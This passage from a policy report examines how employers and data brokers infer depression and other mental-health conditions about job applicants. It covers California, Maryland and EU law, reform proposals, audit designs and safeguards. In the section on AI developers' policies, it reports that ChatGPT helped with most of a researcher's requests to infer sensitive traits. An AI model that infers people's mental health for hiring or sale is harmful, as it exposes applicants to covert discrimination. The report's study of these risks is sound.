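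A complete ban on sales could face a free-speech challenge. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of records showing which drugs doctors prescribed and the use of those records in marketing. The court objected that the law singled out marketing and particular speakers, so Maryland's more general ban may be easier to defend.

### California's privacy law

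California's privacy law protects every resident of the state and has no exclusion for employment, so it covers job applicants. It applies to any business that has annual revenue of more than about $25 million; buys, sells or shares data on at least 100,000 people or households; or makes at least half its revenue from selling or sharing data. It usually wouldn't apply to a small employer, but it would apply to many data brokers.

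The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1223* (2024) defines personal information to include profiles of a person's "psychological trends" and predispositions, and classifies information that a business collects and analyses about someone's health as sensitive. Together, these definitions cover most depression scores, but they exclude information that people have made public.

The main weakness is that people have to object, and someone who doesn't know she has a depression score is unlikely to do so. A business can usually infer and sell such a label until the person opts out of the sale. IAPP's *Some health data is extra super sensitive* explains that businesses must also let people limit the use and disclosure of sensitive data.

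#### Risk assessments for inferences about applicants

California's newer regulations, published by the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy (2026), require a business to assess the risks before it uses automated processing to infer a job applicant's health, "including mental health," from systematic observation of that person as an applicant.

That description covers software that watches applicants during a test or an interview, but not a score based on what an applicant did at home before she applied. The regulations would probably still require a risk assessment for such a score, because a business must also assess the risks before it sells personal information, processes sensitive information, uses automated technology for a significant decision, or infers someone's health from her presence in a sensitive location.

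The assessment's stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing if the risks to people's privacy outweigh the benefits. But the business weighs these itself, and it can count benefits to itself. It has to submit the full assessment only if the agency or the attorney general asks for it, and then it has 30 days. A business that was already processing data in one of these ways when the regulations took effect has until December 31, 2027 to complete its first assessment, so it may not have one to submit if a regulator asks today.

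From January 1, 2027, businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions must also notify people beforehand and tell them about their rights to opt out and to get information about the technology. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. They may therefore not apply to an employer whose recruiters consider a score along with other evidence.

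#### The deletion platform

California's Delete Act lets residents ask all registered data brokers at once to delete their data, through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). The platform opened to the public in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on August 1. By the beginning of October, more than 550,000 Californians had signed up, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), and the platform covered more than 650 brokers. 99% of users had had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more.

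These figures show that brokers are responding, but not what they deleted, which could be a depression score or an old address. The 550,000 users are only about 2% of the state's adults. People who have told nobody about a condition may have the most to gain from the platform, but the figures don't show whether they use it.

In principle, a depression score is the kind of data that brokers must delete. JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live* lists inferences and data about people's use of health apps and websites among the types covered. But the broker must first find the score. Users of the platform enter details such as an email address and phone number, and can add their phone's advertising ID. Advertising segments are often attached to that ID, so a broker may fail to find someone's mental health segment if she leaves the ID out.

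CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains brokers' possible replies to a deletion request. "Record not found" may mean that the broker has nothing on the user or only that it couldn't match her details. "Opted out of sale" means her details matched several people, in which case the broker may keep the data but can't sell or share it. "Exempted" means the law lets the broker keep the data, as it does with public records and information the user gave the broker directly. A broker may therefore have labelled a user even if she sees no deletions.

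Brokers have a strong financial reason to comply with deletion requests. Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* reports fines of $200 a day for each person whose request a broker fails to process. A broker that ignored requests from 1,000 people for ten days could owe $2 million, compared with the $45,000 Datamasters paid for failing to register.

The Delete Act, like Washington's law, excludes companies to the extent that the FCRA covers them. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.99.80* reproduces the exclusion. A screening firm's report about an applicant's posts may therefore survive a deletion request, but the applicant should get the FCRA's notice and right to dispute errors. A company that claims the exclusion but ignores those duties would be breaking the law, and a regulator should ask it for its FCRA procedures.

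California's data broker register may not help much in finding brokers that sell mental health labels. Brokers must disclose whether they collect certain kinds of data. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) lists several, including reproductive health data and precise location. Mental health is not on the list, though the list is not complete.

Deleting a broker's copy also doesn't delete the copies the broker has already sold. Under current law, a business that bought data about someone can refuse to delete it because it did not collect the data from that person. A law signed in September 2026 will end that exception on January 1, 2027, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). An applicant could then ask a large employer to delete a score it had bought, but she would have to suspect that the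 employer had one, and other exemptions might still apply.

### Inferred health data in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any kind of organisation that holds the data, and it protects job applicants like anyone else. Article 9 bans the processing of "special categories" of data, including health data, unless an exception applies. Under the GDPR's explanatory text, health data includes information about a person's past, current or future mental health, so a forecast can count. Explicit consent is one exception to the ban, but regulators doubt that applicants can freely refuse an employer.

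The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted special-category data broadly. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required the publication of officials' declarations of interests, including their partners' names. A reader can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name. The court ruled that publishing data from which people could deduce a sensitive fact counts as processing special-category data. By the same reasoning, posts and phone records could become health data when a company uses them to infer depression.

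Case C-21/23, decided in October 2024, concerned health more directly. A German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. The court held that the customers' names, delivery addresses and order details were health data because an order probably revealed something about the customer's health, even though the customer might have been buying for someone else. A person who searches for an antidepressant's side effects might also be doing so for someone else.

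In the same judgment, the court accepted that national law may let a competitor sue over a breach of the GDPR, as the pharmacist's rival had done. In hiring, a vendor that follows the rules might sue one that doesn't, even if no applicant has found out about their score.

A third ruling matters because so many of these labels are wrong. In a July 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), the court said that the ban on processing special-category data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct or the company was trying to obtain sensitive information. A company therefore can't defend a depression label by pointing out that its model is often mistaken. Maryland's law, by contrast, depends on what the company uses the data for.

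It is still unclear whether the GDPR gives special protection to proxies for mental health conditions. Horiuchi notes that the GDPR has no category for inferences about the mind as such, so a score for emotional instability gets special protection only if it reveals something the regulation lists, such as health. A vendor would say the score measures a personality trait rather than health. A regulator could reply that neuroticism correlates strongly with depression, but the court has not decided a case like that.

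Even if a score isn't health data, the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Horiuchi adds that, under guidance endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, an employer can't avoid this rule by having a recruiter approve every score without really considering it. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to disagree.

#### The Digital Omnibus

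The court's approach could make almost any data count as health data if a company can infer depression from shopping, sleep and pronouns. A ban that broad would be hard to enforce. In 2025, the European Commission considered a narrower rule while preparing the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. A leaked draft would have limited special protection to data that directly reveals a sensitive fact, so a depression label inferred from ordinary posts might have lost that protection.

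The Commission dropped that change from the proposal it published in November 2025. The proposal did include a new exception for sensitive data that remains in AI systems despite efforts to avoid or remove it. The EU has since adopted the part of the package that amends the AI Act, but the GDPR changes are in a separate proposal. Anyone assessing a European product should check the status of that proposal before relying on the present text of Article 9.

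### Why the emotion-recognition ban misses text

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned most software that infers people's emotions at work or in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines also apply the ban to recruitment. The ban appears to cover software that reads an applicant's posts and reports that she is sad.

Horiuchi traces the difficulty to two provisions of the act. Article 3(39) limits the definition of an emotion-recognition system to systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices, but the ban in Article 5(1)(f) doesn't repeat that limit. Under the Commission's guidelines, the limit applies to the ban too, so the ban doesn't cover the analysis of what people write. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could still interpret the ban more broadly.

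As the Commission interprets it, the EU ban stops an employer from analysing an applicant's voice in an interview for signs of sadness, but not from analysing a transcript of the same interview. One example in California's regulations is a company that films job interviews and uses emotion-recognition technology, with no human involved, to decide whom to hire. California requires that company to assess the risks first, while the EU ban would normally prohibit this use of biometric data.

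The AI Act still covers text analysis in hiring, because it classes AI systems used to filter or evaluate job applicants as high-risk. Makers and users of these systems will have duties such as ensuring data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, as Horiuchi explains. Until then, the GDPR and national employment and equality laws are the main protection in the EU against a depression score inferred from text.

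### Brain signals and posts

Several places have passed laws to protect brain data, which wearable devices such as headbands can record. California's Senate Bill 1223 classified "neural data" as sensitive, but defined it as information generated by measuring the nervous system and "not inferred from nonneural information." Colorado's law also requires measurement of the nervous system, and covers biological data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people. Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and information derived from it.

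In Horiuchi's example of the instability score, California's amendment would give special protection to the brain recording but not to the applicant's posts. An employer or vendor could therefore avoid the neural rule by using posts instead of brain recordings. Horiuchi raises this as a possibility and doesn't claim that any company has done it.

The neural amendment leaves a larger gap in protection for personality scores, the kind employers are most likely to use, than for depression scores. California already treats data analysed about someone's health as sensitive, whatever its source. A score labelled "depression" would therefore be protected even if a company inferred it from non-public posts, but one labelled "emotional stability" might not be.

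There is a reasonable case for extra rules on brain devices, but it does not justify leaving inferences from posts with weaker protection. A person can edit a post or choose not to write it, but has much less control over what a sensor records, and some devices can also act on the brain. Horiuchi accepts these differences and would add duties for invasive or closely integrated devices.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2025) is broader than the neural-data laws, applying the same ethical principles to neural and non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states. It recommends that governments consider treating both as sensitive. It also recommends safeguards against making access to services conditional on such data, and against using the data for targeted advertising without free and informed consent.

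The Recommendation is not binding. Horiuchi points out that it also does not specify when a rule should apply, who would have to follow it or what an affected person could do. An applicant could not sue an employer for ignoring it, but legislators could use it as a reason to extend neural-data laws to posts and phone records.

### Three proposals for reform

#### A right to reasonable inferences

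Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law gives people too little control over what companies infer about them. Their proposal covers "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and influence important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are reliable. The affected person could challenge the inference afterwards.

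An employer that used the Facebook model from the earlier example would struggle to defend using posts written for friends, to explain why depression matters in an office job, and to justify relying on a flag that is right about one time in five.

Critics can object that "reasonable" is vague, and that companies would claim trade secrets to resist explaining their methods. A more accurate model would also meet the reliability test more easily, which could make its use seem legitimate. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal guards against this by requiring even a perfectly accurate depression score to come from acceptable data and be relevant to the job. The proposal does less about secrecy. People can challenge an inference only if they learn of it, and a company that hides its scores might also ignore the duty to explain them.

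#### Rules triggered by the inference

Horiuchi would apply the same basic rules to an inference whatever data it came from, and would use seven yes-or-no questions to determine how strict the rules are. A secret depression score used to help decide who gets a job would be presumptively banned, because the inference is covert, concerns mental health, a core attribute, and contributes to a major decision. Telling applicants about the scoring would not by itself lift the ban if those who refused it lost their chance at the job.

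If applicants could refuse and still get equal consideration, the employer could use the score, but it would have to validate the score for that use, allow an independent review, and give someone the authority to overrule it. Selling the label to an ordinary advertiser would require the person's explicit permission and limits on who could receive it, which is closer to Washington's rule than to Maryland's.

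One objection is that a legal category for mental-state inference could give dubious scores undeserved official status. Horiuchi replies that being covered by the rules doesn't make a score valid, and that an institution must either justify a score or exclude it. A second objection is that the questions and levels are arbitrary, and that companies will answer the questions in their own favour. Horiuchi accepts that the thresholds are provisional and untested. The scheme would also probably miss a learned proxy like the one in Tufekci's scenario.

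Horiuchi responds to the objection that existing law is enough by proposing to compare the duties with it one by one and add only those that are missing. That list might be short in the EU, where the GDPR already covers many inferences, but it would be much longer in an American state without a privacy law.

#### Rules based on harm and use

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, argued in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that the law should stop using lists of sensitive data. Companies can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data, so a complete list would cover nearly all personal data. He would instead regulate data according to how organisations use it and the harm or risk that results. *What's Privacy Good for?* (Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan, 2025) describes his example of a religious leader who wants people to know his role but not to discriminate against him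 because of it, and who would therefore be helped by a rule against that discrimination rather than by secrecy.

Gajavalli and colleagues asked 400 college and university students what harms they expected if AI inferred personal data about them, either to recommend job candidates or to predict who would drop out of a course. For data about demographics or personality traits, participants expected stereotyping, discrimination and manipulation, but were much less inclined to see the data as inherently private. This fits Solove's argument, because a law that protected only data people consider private would miss some of the harm they fear. The survey measured only students' expectations, so it does not show what happened to real applicants.

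This approach is difficult to apply to hiring because the harm is hard to see. A broker can sell a depression score months before an employer uses it, and a rejected applicant may never connect the rejection to the sale. Solove's focus on risk would let a regulator act before the harm occurs, but the regulator would have to judge the risk of each use. A broker with hundreds of customers can say it doesn't know what they do with its scores.

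Horiuchi sees rules on specific activities and uses as the most serious alternative to the inference trigger, and agrees that they should take priority wherever the law can define the harmful act directly. Rejecting a qualified applicant because of a depression score is such an act, and the ADA already bans it for most employers if they take the score to mean that the applicant is ill now. Another American rule on use would add little unless it also covered small employers and forecasts of future illness. A rule on the inference would add more, because it would let a regulator examine a broker's or vendor's scores before any employer had used them. The regulator would still need a standard for judging those scores, and Wachter and Mittelstadt's questions about acceptable data, relevance and reliability would provide a good one.

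## How to test a hiring process, and which safeguards help

A test of a hiring process should start with an inventory of the scores it uses, because a regulator can't judge a score without knowing that it exists. The later steps cost more and may be unnecessary if an auditor finds an invoice for depression scores.

### List every data source and score

The auditor should ask the employer and each vendor what data they take in about applicants, what scores they calculate, who sees each score and what happens to applicants who score badly. The answers should cover scores that only the ranking software uses, pass marks, keyword lists and, if recruiters use a general-purpose chatbot, their saved instructions and logs.

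An employer's own list of regulated tools is a poor starting point for testing its hiring process. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits* that employers have wide latitude to decide whether their tools meet that definition.

An inventory of the data used in hiring can record a data purchase or a self-harm flag, but it can't reveal a proxy for a mental health condition that a model has learned, because the proxy has no label. It will probably also miss a manager privately looking at an applicant's Instagram, though confidential interviews with recruiters may uncover some of those searches.

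### Ask for the evidence behind each score

Vendors use "validated" to mean different things. One may mean that a score predicts supervisors' ratings, and another that it agrees with a clinical questionnaire. The auditor should ask what outcome the vendor used, whom it tested, how common the outcome was in that group, and how often the score was wrong at the employer's pass mark. Fisher Phillips advises employers to treat an AI score based on social media like any other employment test, which means showing that it predicts job performance and doesn't create a disparate impact.

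A good validation study shows that a score is related to the job, but the score may still contain information about mental health. Emotional stability, for example, could predict performance and also correlate with depression. A vendor that won't share its study may be hiding a bad result or protecting a trade secret. A buyer can choose another vendor, but a regulator may need legal powers to see the study.

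### Compare test questions with clinical questionnaires

Two psychologists, working separately, can compare each question in a hiring test with the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, a standard anxiety questionnaire and an adult ADHD checklist, and mark the questions that cover the same symptoms. The auditor then needs the scoring key to find out whether admitting to worry or poor concentration lowers an applicant's score.

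This step costs little, and it produces the kind of evidence that mattered in *Karraker* and in the ACLU's complaint about Emotify. It also bears on the Department of Justice's guidance that a game or personality test must measure the relevant skills and not an applicant's impairment.

A hiring test can share wording with a depression questionnaire and still measure something different. The PHQ-9, for example, asks about the past two weeks, whereas hiring tests usually ask what someone is like in general. Scores can also be related to depression when the questions don't overlap. Questions about tidiness and planning measure conscientiousness, on which people with depression tend to score lower. A game or a CV-ranking program may have no questions to compare.

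### Check the scores against PHQ-9 answers

To find out whether a score tracks depression, researchers need volunteers whose symptoms they know. The volunteers should not be applying to the employer, and an independent group should hold their answers. Asking real applicants about their symptoms would give the employer information it isn't supposed to have, and asking before a job offer would probably be an unlawful medical inquiry in the US.

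Each volunteer takes the hiring test, or lets the software process her CV or posts, and fills in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. The employer receives only the overall results. Because the PHQ-9 asks about suicidal thoughts, the researchers need a plan for helping anyone who reports them. Alternatively, they could use the PHQ-8, which leaves out that question.

The researchers can then calculate how strongly the score correlates with symptoms, and what share of people above and below the PHQ-9 cut-off would pass at the employer's threshold. The pass rates are more useful because they show how relying on the score would affect applicants.

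A small panel can miss a weak correlation between scores and symptoms. With 200 volunteers, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about ±0.14. If scores and symptoms follow bell curves, a model with an AUC of 0.55, like the phone-sensor model, would correlate with PHQ-9 totals at only about 0.1. Researchers would need about 780 volunteers for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. A vendor's report of "no significant relationship" in 50 people is therefore very weak evidence that no relationship exists.

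Volunteers also have no job at stake, so they may admit to more worry than applicants would. This could make the link look stronger than it is in practice. Even a strong link doesn't show that recruiters act on the score.

### Send matched applications

The auditor can test the decision itself by sending matched applications, as researchers do in correspondence experiments. The mental health signal that distinguishes them has to appear in material the process uses, such as a gap on the CV if software ranks applicants, or a public post if the employer checks social media.

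The number of applications depends on the size of the difference the auditor wants to detect. The callback rates in the American experiment with software jobs, about 15% and 22%, make a useful example. For two equal groups, a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

applications in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the callback rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With these rates,

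n = 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.1716) / 0.07² ≈ 480

The auditor would therefore need about 480 applications per group, or 960 in total. Even then, the test would miss a real difference of this size one time in five. If the gap were half as large, 15% versus 18.5%, the auditor would need about 1,780 applications per group.

Few employers advertise enough suitable jobs to be tested individually with invented applications. A regulator could pool employers that use the same vendor, but the result would be an average across the pool and might not be true of any one employer. The invented applications also take up recruiters' time, so the auditor should promptly turn down any interview offers.

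Testing the software directly is much easier. The auditor can run the same CV through it once with the signal and once without, using the employer's real settings. Even if the signal changes the outcome for only 20 CVs, the result is statistically significant at the 5% level when 15 or more of those do worse with it. Language models can answer differently each time, so the auditor should repeat each run. Kamruzzaman and Kim have published the data and code from their test of disability disclosure, and a buyer could adapt them to test the model in its own product. The design that Keita and colleagues used for gender and race would also work for signs of depression.

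When applications that match except for a sign of a mental health condition get different outcomes, that is strong evidence that the sign affected the outcome, but it doesn't show why. The method is hard to use when the inference comes from a year of posts or phone records, because an auditor can't easily invent a convincing history. If the auditor tests only the software, the result doesn't cover what the recruiter does next.

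### Why ordinary bias audits miss this harm

Many employers already commission bias audits, but the audit required by the Rules of the City of New York covers only sex, race and ethnicity. It leaves out disability, so a good result could falsely reassure a buyer. Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the ACLU, cite research that attributes this omission partly to industry lobbying.

The audits rely on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. A common rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but it isn't the legal standard. The table applies the rule to depression, using the invented examples from earlier sections.

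| Screening method | Pass rate with depression | Pass rate without | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability test, full gap between groups | 31% | 80% | 0.39 |
| Emotional stability test, half the gap | 57% | 80% | 0.71 |
| Rejecting everyone with a CV gap | 60% | 85% | 0.71 |
| Shortlisting half by Facebook score | 26% | 52% | 0.50 |
| Shortlisting half by phone-sensor score | 44% | 51% | 0.87 |

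Four of the five methods fall below 0.8, but a New York auditor would never calculate these ratios.

Adding disability to the law would help less than one might expect, because employers rarely know which applicants have depression. Suppose 20 of the 80 applicants with depression disclosed it, and the tool selected half of all applicants regardless of health. About 13% of the time, it would select seven or fewer of those 20 by chance alone and appear to break the four-fifths rule. Applicants who disclose their depression may also differ from those who keep it private, whom an inference would expose.

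An auditor who lacks data on applicants' mental health can't safely guess who is depressed, because that would create the labels the audit is meant to find. New York City forbids auditors to use inferred demographic data, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Auditors can avoid guessing by testing the hiring process with a panel of people who consent to share their mental health information.

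The New York audits have other weaknesses. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. If real data is scarce, they may use test data, for which the city sets no requirements. The law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result. Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They concluded that many tools might break the four-fifths rule once applicants with missing race or sex data were accounted for. Data on whether an applicant has depression would be missing for nearly everyone.

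Employers may also be more likely to publish favorable audits. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found only 14 audit reports, most with ratios above the threshold. The researchers suggested that lawyers may consider breaking the law less risky than publishing evidence that could be used in a discrimination suit. The risk of getting caught has been low. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025.

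### What platforms can do

The most direct safeguard on the platform's side is to not calculate mental health labels, because nobody can sell or leak a label that doesn't exist. The platform loses some advertising income, however, and may be unable to offer help to users in crisis. Outsiders also can't easily verify whether a platform is calculating the labels.

Another company with access to the raw data could still make the inference. Deleting old records reduces that risk, but perhaps not by much, since Zaman and Garimella could infer country and gender from a small part of a chat history.

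Engineers have also proposed technical protections, but most protect the data that goes into the software rather than the inferences it produces, which are what could be sold or used in hiring. In *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms*, Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi (2025) reviewed 62 papers from 2019 to 2024 on protecting privacy in software that infers emotions. Researchers treated the input, such as a voice recording, as sensitive in 39 of the papers. They considered whether the inference itself was sensitive in only six.

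The most common method was federated learning, which trains a model on many people's devices without sending their raw data to a central server. Other studies used encryption, or trained models to ignore a speaker's age or identity while still detecting emotions. These methods can stop a thief from stealing recordings, but they don't stop an employer from using the finished model. Gajavalli and colleagues point out that differential privacy has the same limit. It mathematically guarantees that nobody can trace a model's output back to the people whose data trained it, but it doesn't protect a job candidate whom the model assesses later.

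Only two of the 62 papers describe attempts to block the inference. In one, researchers added noise to speech so that software could not recognise emotions. In the other, they altered images of faces to hide brief involuntary expressions. A similar tool for text would have to reword people's posts, and it could not hide a gap on a CV. Chowdhary and colleagues conclude that technical measures alone may not solve the problem, and suggest that researchers could also refuse to build such systems.

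Some evidence supports showing people what software could infer about them. Radway and colleagues found that participants who saw the inferences drawn from their phones could become less willing to share data, though some found the experience distressing. The researchers recommend that phones preview such inferences before a user grants an app access, preferably without sending data off the phone, and that apps ask separately for permission to infer sensitive traits. These measures would help with apps people choose to install, but not with a score that an employer buys.

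### What employers can do

An employer that stops checking applicants' social media can no longer infer mental health conditions that way, and it loses almost nothing except the chance to spot the occasional threat or racist post. The ban fails if managers keep searching informally, so the employer has to tell them to stop and ask them whether they have.

Employers that want to keep the checks can have a separate reviewer screen the results before they reach whoever makes the hiring decision. MTAS's *Social Media*, guidance for Tennessee's cities, recommends that a trained reviewer pass on only verified facts relevant to the job and leave out medical information. It also recommends that cities let applicants explain anything damaging and not hold a lack of online activity against them. The latter would protect someone who had stopped posting because of depression. Fisher Phillips also recommends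 a separate reviewer, either a vendor or a compliance officer outside the hiring chain.

This is sensible advice, but neither source cites a test showing that it reduces discrimination. The main drawback is the staff time required, and a firm with five employees may have nobody to act as reviewer. The separation can also fail if the reviewer writes something vague, such as "concerns about stability," which passes on the inference without the post behind it. A short form with fixed, job-related categories would make that harder. An auditor could test the arrangement by planting a post about depression in the material for an invented applicant and checking what reaches the hiring manager.

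Employers must also decide how long to keep the results. Fisher Phillips advises deleting or anonymising social-media data after the hiring decision unless there is a legitimate reason to keep it, such as defending a discrimination claim. Deletion protects applicants from leaks but can also destroy the evidence a rejected applicant would need for such a claim. An archive that recruiters can't open would serve that applicant better and would fit California's record-keeping rule.

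Using a separate reviewer doesn't help with personality tests or ranking software. For those, the employer has to drop the score, change the pass mark or find another test. The Department of Justice also advises employers to tell applicants what technology they will use and how it will evaluate them, so that applicants can decide whether to ask for an accommodation.

### What AI developers can do

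AI developers can forbid customers from using their models for mental health inference in hiring. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban classifying people by personal traits, including by "inferring sensitive attributes." They also ban inferring emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and require human review of high-stakes employment decisions. OpenAI can grant individual partners exceptions to some of its rules.

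Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Customers that use Anthropic's models to screen or rank candidates must have a qualified person review each recommendation, with authority to change it, and must tell candidates that AI was involved. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bans tracking people without their consent. It also bans automated employment decisions that seriously harm someone's rights and are made without human supervision.

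A depression score looks like a sensitive attribute under OpenAI's terms, but a vendor could argue that Anthropic's terms on emotion don't cover it because depression is a condition. Anthropic's section on surveillance also exempts analysis that people have agreed to, and an applicant may have agreed by clicking through a required form. None of the human-review rules would reliably catch a learned proxy for a mental health condition, since the reviewer would see only an ordinary low ranking.

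AI providers' usage terms change, so a buyer should check the current version. An earlier *Usage policy update* from Anthropic limited the company's employment safeguards to consumer-facing uses and excluded dealings between businesses. The current requirements apply to anyone who uses its products for employment recommendations.

There is little evidence that these policies prevent misuse. ChatGPT helped with most of Hussain's requests about inferring sensitive traits. The current terms are newer than that test, but new terms alone don't change how a model responds. Developers also can't easily monitor models that customers run on their own computers. Several of the studies described earlier used such models, including the one behind the Ash depression scores. Usage policies are still useful because they give a developer grounds to cut off a vendor and give a buyer a simple question to ask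 about the vendor's contract.

### What individuals can do

An applicant can post less and, where the law allows, ask data brokers to show her the file they hold on her or delete it. Californians who used the state's deletion platform got data removed, but nobody has shown that this improved anyone's chances of getting a job. Deletion takes a little time and fails if the broker can't match her details or has already sold the data.

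An applicant who posts less gives a model less data, although a vendor might score her anyway. If she stops posting about a bad month, she may also lose the support of friends who would have replied. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) found that workers facing emotion-detecting software managed the feelings they displayed to keep their real ones private, which is itself work. Some recruiters also prefer an active profile, so posting less could count against her.

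In New York City, employers must notify resident applicants at least ten business days before using a covered tool, and must name the characteristics the tool will assess. An applicant who sees "emotional stability" on that list could ask for an accommodation or consult a lawyer. But the notice may be hard to find, because the employer can post it on a general careers page. A search described by Consumer Reports found notices at only 12 of 267 employers.

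None of these steps changes the questions on a personality test or how software treats a gap on a CV. Individuals can reduce their exposure to brokers and casual searches, but it would be unreasonable to make them responsible for the rest.

### The cost to clinical screening

The strongest argument against broad restrictions is that they could block software that helps people with untreated depression. A ban on all mental health inference would stop a clinic from using a model like Ash's even if a patient asked for it. Limits on collecting data also have drawbacks. Chowdhary and colleagues found 13 papers whose researchers saw privacy as an obstacle to gathering enough data, and some of these researchers warned that the resulting models would be less representative. This is a serious concern for depression models, which already work poorly for Black participants.

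Restrictions aimed at hiring would have very little effect on clinical screening, because a clinic doesn't need to send its results to a recruiter. Developers already make a similar distinction. OpenAI and Anthropic make medical exceptions to their rules on inferring emotions, and Anthropic allows mental health assessment if a qualified person reviews it. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* bars inferring sensitive information without the consents the law requires, so it can allow screening when the patient agrees. Federated learning and encryption are also more useful in a clinic than in hiring, because the patient wants the inference and mainly needs protection from leaks.

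Keeping scores away from employers might also make screening easier, because patients who fear for their jobs have a good reason to refuse to share their data. Most of the emergency patients whom Eichstaedt and colleagues approached did not agree to share theirs. Nobody has tested whether a firm ban on using scores in hiring would persuade more people to take part.
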